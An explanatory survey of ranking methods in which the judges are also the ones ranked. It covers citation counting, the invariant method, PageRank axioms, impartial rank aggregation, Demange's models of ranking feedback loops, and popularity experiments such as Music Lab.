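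Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a later laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a series of yes-or-no proposals they knew in advance. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair had set the order to suit herself. They did little to punish such chairs, who returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did.

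### How hard is it to choose which candidates to add or remove?

Someone who can add or remove candidates must still work out which changes will elect the candidate she wants. With ten possible additions there are 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but the number doubles with each further candidate. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that under plurality this problem is NP-hard, both for adding candidates and for removing them. The problem is easy if she wants to make candidate X the Condorcet winner, because removing every candidate who beats or ties with X is enough and adding candidates can never help. Adding clones is also easier, and Berker and colleagues cite a 2011 result that fast methods can find which clones to add under many common rules. As with false ballots, NP-hardness offers little protection in an election with only a few candidates.

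## What changes when those being ranked also do the ranking?

In a peer ranking, the voters are also the options, whereas the previous sections mostly kept the two apart. For example, journals cite one another, web pages link to one another, and coauthors may rank one another's contributions to settle the order of their names on a paper. The designer must decide whether highly ranked judges should count for more than low-ranked ones. Judges also have a new reason to misreport, since a false report may improve their own place.

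### Counting citations and weighting them

Suppose three journals of the same size, A, B and C, cite one another. A splits its citations equally between B and C, B gives 70 per cent to A and 30 per cent to C, and C cites only B.

The simplest method adds up the shares that each journal receives, so every citing journal has the same weight. B gets 0.5 from A and 1 from C, for a total of 1.5. C's total is 0.8 and A's is 0.7, so the order is B, C, A.

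The invariant method, which dates from a 1976 paper by Pinski and Narin, weights each journal's citations by that journal's own score:

*r*(A) = 0.7*r*(B)

*r*(B) = 0.5*r*(A) + *r*(C)

*r*(C) = 0.5*r*(A) + 0.3*r*(B)

Only the ratios between the scores matter, so we can set *r*(B) to 1. The first equation then gives *r*(A) = 0.7, and the third gives *r*(C) = 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The second equation also holds, because 0.35 + 0.65 = 1. The order is now B, A, C. A has overtaken C because all of A's citations come from B, the highest-scoring journal, while more than half of C's score comes from A.

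| | Share from A | Share from B | Share from C | Count | Invariant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| To B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| To C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

If *P* is the grid of shares in the middle three columns and *r* is the list of scores, the three equations become *r* = *Pr*. They have one solution, apart from the choice of scale, whenever a chain of citations leads from every journal to every other.

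Counting is the first step towards this solution, because if every journal starts with a weight of 1, the first round of scores is the count. Using those scores as weights in a second round gives A 1.05 and C 0.8, so A passes C. The third round puts C ahead again, but later rounds settle at about 1.28 for B, 0.89 for A and 0.83 for C, in the same ratios as before. When journals differ in size, the invariant method also divides each journal's total by its number of articles.

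### What singles out the invariant method

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2004), in *The measurement of intellectual influence*, proved that the invariant method is the only one with four properties:

- Multiplying all of a journal's references by the same number changes no scores, so a journal doesn't gain influence by printing longer bibliographies.
- If there are only two journals, with equal numbers of articles and references, their scores are in the same ratio as the citations they receive from each other.
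- If all journals have equal numbers of articles and references, one can remove a journal and pass the citations it received on to the journals it cited, in proportion, without changing the other scores.
- If one splits journals into identical smaller copies, each copy has the same score as the original.

We can work out the scores in the example from the second and third properties alone. If we remove A, the 70 per cent that B gave to A is split equally between B and C. B now gives 35 per cent of its citations to itself and 65 per cent to C, while C still gives everything to B, so by the second property their scores are in the ratio 1 to 0.65. If we remove C instead, A gives everything to B, and B gives 70 per cent to A, so the scores of B and A are in the ratio 1 to 0.7.

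The third property is the most demanding, because it requires influence to pass through any number of intermediate journals without weakening. Serrano's sceptical reply, *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence* (2004), identifies another property that the invariant method violates, so no method can have both this property and all the original ones. Serrano also doubts that the original properties remain appealing once a ranking distinguishes between types of citation. For instance, a citation that refutes an article adds as much to a journal's score as one that builds on it.

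### PageRank and its axioms

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, applies the same idea to web pages. Each page divides its score equally among its links. But many web pages have no links, and no chain of links connects some pages to others, so *r* = *Pr* may not have a single solution. The version in use therefore gives every page a base score and passes on only part of the rest. Was and Skibski (2020), in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, write it as

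score(v) = *a* × (the sum of score(u) ÷ links(u) over all links from a page u to v) + base(v),

where the decay factor *a* is usually about 0.85 or 0.9. One can picture a person who follows a random link with probability *a* and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is proportional to the share of time she spends there.

The decay factor *a* can change the ranking. If the three journals were web pages with equal base scores, C would rank above A if *a* were below 0.4, as when we count shares, and below A if *a* were above 0.4, as under the invariant method.

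In 2005 Alon Altman and Moshe Tennenholtz found five axioms that single out an idealized PageRank, with no decay and a chain of links between any two pages. Altman (2007), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Ranking Systems*, explains them. They refer only to the order of the pages and not to numerical scores. Was and Skibski later checked them against PageRank with decay, which fails three of the five:

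| Axiom | What it requires | Holds with decay? |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | Renaming the pages does not affect the ranking. | Yes |
| Self edge | If a page adds a link to itself, it may rise, but the order of the other pages stays the same. | No |
| Vote by committee | A page can link to several new pages, each of which links to all its former targets, without changing the order of the original pages. | No |
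| Collapsing | Merging two pages with the same targets but no shared incoming links does not change the order of the other pages. | Yes |
| Proxy | If several equally ranked pages link only to one page, which links to the same number of targets, one can remove that page and link each source directly to one target without changing the order of the rest. | No |

With decay, vote by committee and proxy fail because each intermediate page passes on only a fraction *a* of what it receives. The self-edge axiom holds without decay because when a page with *m* links adds a link to itself, every other score falls relative to its own by the same factor, *m*/(*m* + 1), and the other pages keep their order. With decay, pages that depend on its links lose more than pages whose scores come mainly from their base scores, so their order can change.

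These failures mean that the 2005 theorem doesn't explain PageRank with decay, the method that search engines use. They don't show that this method is worse. The axioms describe the idealized method without showing that anyone should want it, and it is hard to see why a page should be able to rise by linking to itself.

Was and Skibski fill this gap with six other properties, and only PageRank with decay satisfies all six. Removing an isolated page changes no other score. Removing a link affects only the scores of pages reachable from the page it starts on. Copying all of a page's links any number of times has no effect. Two pages with equal scores and the same number of links can swap link targets without changing any score. Merging two pages with identical links adds their scores together and leaves all other scores unchanged. An isolated page's score equals its base.

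The rule about copying links makes sense on the web, where links are easy to add. It makes less sense in tennis, where researchers have used PageRank to find the best player in history by treating each match as a link from the loser to the winner. Was and Skibski point out that multiplying the top player's defeats by 1,000 would leave every score unchanged, so that player would still rank first despite having lost the most matches.

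### Transitivity and ranked independence

Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* that no rule can consistently rank the pages of every network just by comparing the ranks of the pages that link to them. Such a rule would be simpler than one that uses numerical scores. In their setting, each judge can vote for any number of others, just as a page can link to any number of pages. Arrow's conflict does not arise with such yes-or-no votes, so the impossibility is entirely due to the judges also being the options.

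One possible requirement for ranking web pages is transitivity, which concerns a page's supporters, the pages that link to it. Suppose we can pair each of X's supporters with a different supporter of Y that ranks at least as high. Then Y must rank at least as high as X, and strictly higher if any of Y's paired supporters ranks strictly higher than its partner or if Y has supporters left over. A weaker version applies only when paired supporters link to the same number of pages. PageRank satisfies only the weaker version, because a page that links to many others passes less of its score to each.

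Ranked independence requires the order of X and Y to depend only on how their supporters rank against one another, not on the supporters' names or numerical scores. If two lower-ranked supporters outweigh one higher-ranked supporter in one comparison, the same must hold in every comparison between two lower-ranked supporters and one higher-ranked supporter.

Two networks of five pages are enough to show that the requirements conflict:

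| Page | Supporters in network 1 | Supporters in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M | X, Y | X, Y |
| N | X, Y | X, Y |
| X | M, N | M, N |
| Y | none | M, N, Z |
| Z | M, N | none |

M and N have the same supporters, so they tie in both networks. In network 1, Y has no supporters and ranks below M, N and X. If M ranked at least as high as X, then X's supporters (M and N) would be stronger than M's supporters (X and Y), and transitivity would put X above M. This is a contradiction, so X must rank above M.

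In network 2, Y has all of X's supporters and one more, so Y ranks above X. Y must also rank above M, since otherwise Y's supporters, M and N, would be stronger than M's supporters, X and Y. M must rank above X, because if X ranked at least as high as M, M's supporters would be stronger than X's and transitivity would put M above X, contradicting that assumption.

In both networks, one of M's supporters ranks above both of X's supporters and the other ranks below both. Ranked independence therefore requires M and X to be in the same order in both networks, but transitivity requires opposite orders. Altman and Tennenholtz show that the conflict remains even if each judge casts exactly one vote, if buyers rate only sellers and sellers only buyers, or if chains of votes connect everyone.

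A designer can keep either requirement by dropping or weakening the other. *Reputation Systems* (Tennenholtz, 2012; first appeared in 2004) describes a method that keeps transitivity. It ranks pages by their number of supporters, then repeatedly breaks ties in favour of the page with stronger supporters. The method never reverses an order it has already set, so it cannot cycle.

A ranking rule can satisfy both ranked independence and transitivity if transitivity requires one page to rank strictly above another only when each of its paired supporters ranks strictly above its counterpart. Altman and Tennenholtz give an efficient method, recursive in-degree, that meets both conditions. It ranks pages by their number of supporters and breaks ties by the strongest supporter, whose strength it judges in the same way. In a network of nine pages, a page gets the value 0.32 if it has three supporters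 and the strongest of them has two supporters, which have none themselves. The drawback is that when two pages have the same number of supporters, only the strongest supporter of each affects their order.

A plain count of votes is the only rule that satisfies ranked independence, always rewards an extra vote, and disregards voters' names. It also ignores the voters' own standing. PageRank takes that standing into account and satisfies weak transitivity, but it violates ranked independence because it uses numerical scores.

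Tennenholtz also considers votes that are complaints, as on a trading website. If A complains about B and B complains about C, A is the most reliable because nobody has complained about A. B should come last because its critic is reliable. C should come second because the only complaint about it comes from B, who is less reliable.

### Judges who care about their own place

Under all these methods, a judge may be able to improve its own place. In the three-journal example, if C gives 10 per cent of its citations to itself and the rest to B, its invariant score rises from 0.65 to 0.72, and it moves ahead of A. Ignoring self-citations would prevent this, but a journal could still gain by withholding citations from a rival. If the ranking simply counts shares, A can move from third to second by giving all its citations to B, which leaves C with 0.3.

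People who publish web pages have manipulated search rankings for as long as those rankings have mattered. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* defines this "spam" as an attempt to get an undeservedly high rank, and gives it as one reason to combine several rankings. Search engines once relied mainly on how often the words of a query appeared on a page, which the page's author could easily change. Links from other pages are harder to control. According to Was and Skibski, one of the original aims of PageRank was to stop authors from gaining influence by creating large numbers of links. They add that a page can still raise its score by changing its own links, and they cite work on how groups of pages can rearrange their links to gain together.

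Altman and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, asked whether a ranking rule could remove this temptation by ensuring that no judge's votes affect the judge's own expected place. In a group of two, the members tie if neither votes. If the first votes for the second and the vote moves the second up, the first falls to last place. So a rule cannot remove the temptation if every vote must help the person who receives it.

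They therefore tried three weaker requirements:

- An extra vote never lowers the person who receives it.
- Anyone who has all of another person's supporters ranks at least as high as that person.
- If two groups do not vote for each other, combining them leaves the order within each group unchanged.

Vote counting and PageRank with decay meet all three requirements. But Altman and Tennenholtz prove that a rule can meet any one of them, but no two, if it ties everyone when there are no votes, does not always return the same ranking, and never lets people affect their own expected place.

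Even the rules that meet one of the conditions are artificial. Under one such rule, everybody ties unless a particular member votes for a second member. That vote moves the second member to the top and a third to the bottom. The voter stays in the middle either way and so has no reason to lie, but the rule ignores everyone else's votes.

### Impartial rankings

Judges provide more information when they submit full rankings. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, call a rule impartial if nobody can affect her own place by changing her report. If the rule uses chance, she must not be able to affect her probability of getting any particular place. Impartiality differs from the strategyproofness of ranking rules for outside voters, who care about the whole group ranking. An impartial rule may let a judge change the order of the others, because she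 is assumed to care only about her own place.

Kahng and colleagues had two uses in mind, deciding the order of authors on medical papers and ranking job applicants in an online labour market where the applicants rank one another. An existing method for dividing credit among colleagues lets nobody affect her own share, but sorting people by their shares would not be impartial, because a person could overtake a colleague by reducing the colleague's share.

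Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, prove that a rule without chance cannot be both impartial and unanimous, for any group of two or more. Three people are enough to show why:

1. All three report A, B, C, so by unanimity the result is A, B, C.
2. B switches to C, A, B. By impartiality B stays second, and since everyone still puts A above B, A stays first.
3. A switches to C, A, B. By impartiality A stays first.
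4. C switches to C, A, B. By impartiality C keeps the same place, which is not first. But everyone now ranks C first, so unanimity requires C to come first.

Impartial rules can satisfy weaker conditions in larger groups. For groups of at least four people, Cembrano and colleagues construct an impartial rule under which anyone can finish in any place and moving up on someone's ballot never lowers a person's final position. For groups of at least five, whenever all voters submit the same ranking, another impartial rule returns it. Nobody knows whether an impartial rule can produce every possible ranking and also never lower a person's final position because they moved up on a ballot.

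The rule for five or more people uses only three members' ballots, so nobody else has any influence. Two of them determine the place of the third, and the three together determine everyone else's. The hard part is ensuring that no two people receive the same place. With six or more people, a small change gives everyone some influence by letting the highest-placed person outside the three decide the order of two others.

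### A random committee and its cost

Kahng and colleagues use chance to keep an impartial ranking close to the result of an ordinary rule, such as the Borda rule or the Kemeny rule. Their committee method works as follows:

1. Draw a committee of *k* people at random and number them from 1 to *k*.
2. Reserve places for each member. Member 1 may take place 1, *k* + 1, 2*k* + 1 and so on, member 2 may take place 2, *k* + 2, 2*k* + 2 and so on, and likewise for the rest.
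3. For each member, apply the ordinary rule to the ballots of the other members and note where it puts her. Give her the closest of her reserved places.
4. Apply the ordinary rule to the whole committee's ballots, and put everyone outside the committee into the remaining places in that order.

Suppose 12 people draw a committee of three from among themselves. Each member has her own reserved places, so no two can get the same one. Member 1 can take place 1, 4, 7 or 10, and member 2 can take place 2, 5, 8 or 11. If the ballots of members 2 and 3 put member 1 sixth, she gets place 7. If the ballots of members 1 and 3 also put member 2 sixth, she gets place 5. No member's ballot affects her own place, and the method does not use the ballots of the nine people outside the committee.

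The method loses accuracy by ignoring those ballots and by moving members to reserved places. Every impartial rule loses some accuracy, even one that uses chance. For example, the ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce a three-way tie under the Borda rule. Suppose B cast the first ballot. B would come first by changing it to B, A, C and last by changing it to A, C, B. An impartial rule must give B the same chance of each place in both cases, so it will often misplace B in at least one. Kahng and colleagues extend this example to groups of any size. They show that for every impartial rule, some set of ballots gives at least an even chance that someone lands a third of the list or more from her Borda place.

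They therefore use a more lenient standard that also allows for small changes in opinion. For a chosen error ε and a group of *n* people, the committee needs

*k* = 1 + (2/ε²) ln(*n*³/ε)

members. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, everyone lands within *k* places of where the ordinary rule would put her if the share of voters preferring any one person to another had changed by less than ε. The change may be different for each person. The formula gives these approximate figures:

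| People | Error ε | Committee needed | Greatest displacement, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 35,600 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 8,750 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 7,370 | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4,610 | no guarantee |

For 1,000 people, the formula gives a committee size larger than the whole group. A second method by Kahng and colleagues divides everyone into groups and usually gives each person the exact place that a group other than her own would give her. Its error is at most 4/*k*, where *k*, the number of groups, is the cube root of *n*/ln *n*, rounded down. This limit is just under 10 per cent for a million people but 80 per cent for 1,000.

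These guarantees therefore don't help with a dozen authors or a few dozen job applicants, the cases that motivated the work. In experiments, however, Kahng and colleagues combined their methods with the Kemeny rule and got rankings whose total distance from the ballots was close to the smallest possible.

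## What happens when a published ranking influences the next one?

The methods in the previous section turn a fixed set of citations into a ranking. But researchers who see the ranking may read the top journals more, and they mostly cite what they have read. Their new citations then determine the next ranking. A small lead can grow this way even if nobody misreports anything. The economist Gabrielle Demange modelled this loop in *On the influence of a ranking system* (2012) and showed that, under the invariant method, the final ranking can depend on which journal happened to start ahead.

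### Preferences, reading and citations

Demange's model separates two causes of a citation. An author must read an article and must also find it worth citing. The preference π(i, j) is the probability that an author in journal j cites an article in journal i after reading it. The reading intensity r(i) is the share of authors' reading that comes from journal i. Journal j's new citations are then divided as follows:

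share of j's citations going to i = π(i, j) *r*(i) ÷ (the sum of π(k, j) *r*(k) over all journals k).

An influence function turns the published scores into reading intensities. Demange mainly studies the linear one, under which a journal with twice the score is read twice as much. Demange assumes that preferences never change, that all journals publish the same number of articles, and that there are enough citations for chance to average out. The ranking may also include the previous period's citations.

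### Two journals

Suppose there are two journals, A and B, and each journal's authors would give it 70 per cent of their citations if they read both equally. A starts with 1.1 times B's score, so it is read 1.1 times as much.

A's authors now cite A and B in the ratio 0.7 × 1.1 to 0.3, which gives A 72 per cent of their citations. B's authors cite A and B in the ratio 0.3 × 1.1 to 0.7, which gives A 32 per cent. Adding these shares gives A a score of 1.04 and B a score of 0.96, so the ratio of A's score to B's falls from 1.1 to about 1.083. Under the invariant method, this ratio equals the share A receives from B divided by the share B receives from A, 0.32 to 0.28, so it rises to about 1.143.

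| Preferences with equal reading | Method | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to own journal | Invariant | 1.143 | 11.4 | A has everything |
| 70% to own journal | Counting | 1.083 | 1.017 | Equality |
| 70% to the other journal | Invariant | 1.059 | 1.001 | Equality |
| 70% to the other journal | Counting | 1.083 | 1.017 | Equality |

Under counting, A's lead shrinks because the extra reading only partly changes what people cite. A gets 52.4 per cent of the reading but 52.0 per cent of the citations. The invariant method also gives A's authors more weight than B's, and A's authors favour A. Under that method, B would have ended with everything if it had started ahead.

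When each journal's authors prefer the other journal, the extra weight of A's authors helps B, so the invariant method restores equality faster than counting does.

In all these cases, the two journals' authors disagree. If instead both groups would give A 55 per cent of their citations after reading both journals equally, the ratio of A's score to B's grows by a factor of 55/45 each round under either ranking method. A's share of the total score then approaches 100 per cent from any starting point.

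### Which journals can survive?

With more than two journals, several may survive together. Demange found a condition that any surviving set must meet under the invariant method. It must be possible to give the set's members positive weights *x*(j) such that, with equal reading, every member receives the same weighted total of citations from the set and no outsider receives more:

the sum of π(i, j) *x*(j) over members j = 1 for every member i, and ≤ 1 for every outsider i.

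The condition involves only the members' preferences, because outsiders' preferences stop counting when their scores fall to zero. A single journal meets it if its authors cite it at least as readily as any other journal. Meeting the condition does not guarantee survival. Two journals whose authors each favour their own journal meet it as a pair, but any lead one has over the other grows until only one remains.

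A group of journals that mostly cite one another can end up with all the score. Suppose there are two fields with two journals each. If all four were read equally, each journal would give 40 per cent of its citations to itself, 40 per cent to the other journal in its field and 10 per cent to each journal in the other field. The field that starts ahead ends with all the score. Ignoring self-citations may not prevent this. If each journal instead gives 80 per cent to the other journal in its field, and the two journals in each field start with equal scores, the leading field still ends with all the score.

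In a companion paper, *Collective attention and ranking methods* (2012), Demange extends the result to all "peers' methods", in which a journal with a very low score also has very little weight as a judge. Every such method has several stable end states for some preferences.

A journal can also lead for a while and then disappear. An earlier version of Demange's first paper, *On the influence of rankings* (2011), gives this example, in which each column shows the relative preferences of one journal's authors:

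| | A's authors | B's authors | C's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| For B | 3 | 4 | 2.1 |
| For C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The authors' preferences match the three ballots of the majority cycle. The invariant method initially gives A 0.331, B 0.337 and C 0.332. After twelve rounds the scores are 0.249, 0.397 and 0.353, so B has extended its lead. But A's and B's scores eventually fall to zero, leaving C with a score of 1.

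B's early lead gives its authors more weight, and they prefer C to A, so A declines. But A's authors were the ones who preferred B to C. Once they have little weight, the ranking depends mainly on B's and C's authors, and B's cite C more readily than C's cite B. If the ranking counted shares instead, all three journals would survive, and B would stay first with about 42 per cent of the total score.

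### Methods with a single end state

Counting gives every journal equal weight as a judge, however low its own score. For each journal j, let *s*(j) be the sum of π(i, j) × score(i) over all journals i. This is the chance that one of j's authors cites an article she chose by following the ranking. Demange shows that the end state under counting maximizes the product of these chances. In the example with 70 per cent self-preference, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the two journals have equal scores and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when one journal has the entire score. Apart from special cases, the product has only one maximum, so the starting scores do not affect the end state.

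The handicap-based method, which Demange (2014) introduced in *A ranking method based on handicaps*, gives each option a handicap equal to 1 divided by its score. It finds scores for the options and weights for the judges together. Each option's weighted evaluations, multiplied by its handicap, must add up to the same total, and every judge must give out the same total of handicap points. No other method has all three of these properties:

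- Multiplying all of one judge's evaluations by the same number changes nothing.
- If every judge raises its evaluation of one option by 20 per cent, that option's score rises by 20 per cent relative to the others.
- Options get equal scores whenever a simple count would give them equal scores.

The second property explains what happens when the ranking influences reading. Extra reading multiplies every judge's evaluation of a journal by the same factor, before each judge's citations are scaled back to a fixed total. Each round therefore multiplies a journal's relative score by what that score would be under equal reading. The journal that would lead under equal reading ends up with the entire score, even if it starts far behind. If the journals would tie exactly under equal reading, as in the 70 per cent example, the ratio of their scores stays at 1.1.

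### Searching without a published ranking

Demange compares these results with a model in which authors find articles through other articles. An author reads some articles at random and then, for each one, reads *m* of the articles it cites. Journal i's reading intensity is then

(1/*n*) × [*α* + (1 − *α*) × (the sum of the citation shares that i receives)], where *α* = 1/(1 + *m*),

and *n* is the number of journals. If authors follow four references from each random article, *α* is 0.2. The random articles guarantee every journal some readers, so none disappears. Demange proves that the process has a single end state when *m* is not too large, and conjectures that it always does. If authors could follow references indefinitely, their reading would instead match the invariant scores.

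The effect of the different systems is clearest when the two journals differ slightly. Suppose that if authors read both journals equally, A's authors would give A 70 per cent of their citations and B's authors would give A 35 per cent.

| How authors choose what to read | A's final share of reading |
|---|---|
| Both journals equally | 50% |
| Search with four references per random article | 57% |
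| Published ranking, counting | 71% |
| Published ranking, handicap-based method | 100% |
| Published ranking, invariant method | 100%, or 0% if B starts with more than 1.56 times A's score |

With equal reading, A would get 52.5 per cent of the citations, but with even counting it gets 71 per cent. A ranking that always reaches the same end state therefore doesn't necessarily reflect preferences proportionally.

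Counting can also leave the weaker journal with a lower score than the invariant method does. If A's authors would give B 80 per cent of their citations and B's authors would give A 55 per cent, A ends up with none of the score under counting but about 20 per cent of it under the invariant method.

### The Music Lab experiments

A real market has only one history, so it is hard to know whether a popular song would have succeeded if the first listeners had chosen differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories at once. On their Music Lab website, 14,341 participants chose from 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

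A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and eventually had about 700 participants. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

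In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

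Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within them, because the second used a different layout and drew a different audience, 74 per cent of it female against 36 per cent in the first. Salganik and colleagues do not think this made much difference. But the second experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing download counts from the effect of putting popular songs at the top.

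Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts later tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the apparent popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become more popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular became less so, but the very best songs recovered over time. The inversion also reduced total downloads.

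*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how the best option could recover from a false ranking. Many people may choose the most popular option while a substantial number ignore popularity and choose the best one. Their choices make the best option more popular, which leads others to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead. A false ranking is therefore less likely to last if enough people can and do judge quality for themselves.

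Music Lab supports the idea that displayed popularity reinforces itself, but it doesn't test Demange's explanation of several end states under the invariant method, because the listeners were not on the list and each download counted equally. In Demange's model, counting downloads with linear influence would bring every world to the same ranking in the long run. Each world had at most about 1,000 downloads spread over 48 songs, so chance may still have contributed to the differences between worlds. But those differences had largely stopped changing by the end, which suggests that participants may have responded to popularity more strongly than a linear model assumes.

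### Experiments on websites and news feeds

Later experiments found similar effects elsewhere. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment that randomly gave upvotes to questions on the programming website Stack Overflow, reviews several of them. In one from 2013, a single positive vote on a social news website raised final ratings by 25 per cent. A 2014 study found that early success led to further success on four platforms. On Stack Overflow, an upvote both encourages the person who asked and makes the question more visible, so its effect is hard to attribute to either one alone.

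In an experiment reported in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), the top post in a social media feed consistently got a disproportionate share of attention and engagement, whatever the post was.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied how the rule for updating a ranking affects this feedback loop. Hundreds of participants each clicked one article from a list of up to ten news articles and could then highlight it, which represented liking or sharing. Their choices changed the list that later participants saw.

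One version of the ranking rule gave an article a point for each click and showed everyone the same ranking. The other added 101 points for a click followed by a highlight, and gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants separate rankings based only on their own group's choices. People with more extreme views highlighted more often, so the extra points gave them more influence over the order. Articles they liked rose, and people with more moderate views then clicked on those articles more often. As a result, the articles people read became more extreme, and what the left read differed more from what the right read.

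The experiment changed the points and the personalization together, so it does not show how much each contributed. D'Ignazi and colleagues examined the two separately only in simulations. They measured what people chose to read but did not measure whether the reading changed their opinions.

### Are Demange's assumptions reasonable?

The most important assumption is that influence is linear, because the outcome differs on either side of it. Suppose reading is proportional to a power of the score, with a power of 1 being the linear case. If the power is below 1, no journal's score falls to zero. In the example with 70 per cent self-preference, a power of ½ reduces the ratio from 1.1 to 1.069 in one round under the invariant method, and the journals return to equality. If the power is above 1, the invariant method can leave any single journal with the entire score. Counting can then magnify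 a small lead too, and with a power of 2 the ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.17 in one round.

Readers may also respond to a journal's place in the list instead of its score. Suppose the journal in first place always gets 60 per cent of the reading, however small its lead. With 70 per cent self-preference, it receives 58 per cent of the citations under counting and stays first. Either journal can therefore keep first place indefinitely, so counting no longer has a single end state. The experimental evidence on top positions makes this version at least as plausible as the linear one for feeds and search results. *Sequential choice and self-reinforcing rankings* (Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues, 2022) provides a general framework for such processes and a condition under which the rankings settle.

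Assuming fixed preferences is reasonable over a few years but doubtful over decades, since what researchers read also affects what they value and write. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose earlier work to build on and then changed it. When they could see what was popular, they built more on popular ideas and made less disruptive changes. This reduced diversity, so a ranking may also change the options available to be ranked later. Demange's model cannot capture this effect because it keeps the list of journals fixed.

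Demange also assumes that nobody acts strategically. Editors who understood the loop would have another reason to game the ranking as described in the previous section, because self-citation can help a journal survive under the invariant method. Competing rankings could counteract the loop. Demange notes that researchers may follow several rankings or choose one that suits their interests, which would make their attention less uniform.

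### Search engines and possible remedies

Demange cites measurements of web traffic by Santo Fortunato and colleagues which suggest that search engines spread visits more evenly, although critics argue that ranking pages by popularity keeps good new pages from being noticed. Search engines may spread visits because they show people a larger sample of pages than following links alone would. Searches for unusual subjects may also bring up pages that few people would otherwise find. Links also favour pages that are already popular, so the relevant comparison is with how people would find pages without the ranking.

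One remedy is to add some randomness to the ranking, as Sandeep Pandey and colleagues proposed in 2005. In Demange's two-journal example, with 70 per cent self-preference and the invariant method, the weaker journal survives if authors choose a tenth of their reading at random and the rest by score, but the leader still gets about 90 per cent of the reading. If authors choose three tenths at random, the journals return to equality. However, randomness also makes readers spend more time on articles or pages they may not want. *The Ranking Effect* suggests a milder version for social media, such as shuffling only the top few posts or reordering small groups of posts from time to time.

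Another proposal from 2005, by Junghoo Cho, Sourashis Roy and Robert Adams, accounts for a page's age. An old page has had more time to collect links, so a simple total underrates a good new page. Allowing for age corrects this disadvantage, but it doesn't by itself stop one page's lead over others of the same age from growing.

A more radical remedy is to leave popularity out of the ranking. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) proposes this for websites where residents suggest and support ways to spend public money. Munich's website lets users sort proposals by number of comments, so proposals near the top get more views and then more comments. The proposed feed, FairFeed, ignores these counts, so posting fake comments would not raise a proposal either. The evidence comes from simulations that use other studies' estimates of user behaviour, not data from Munich, so it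 is a better guide to the effects' likely direction than to their size.
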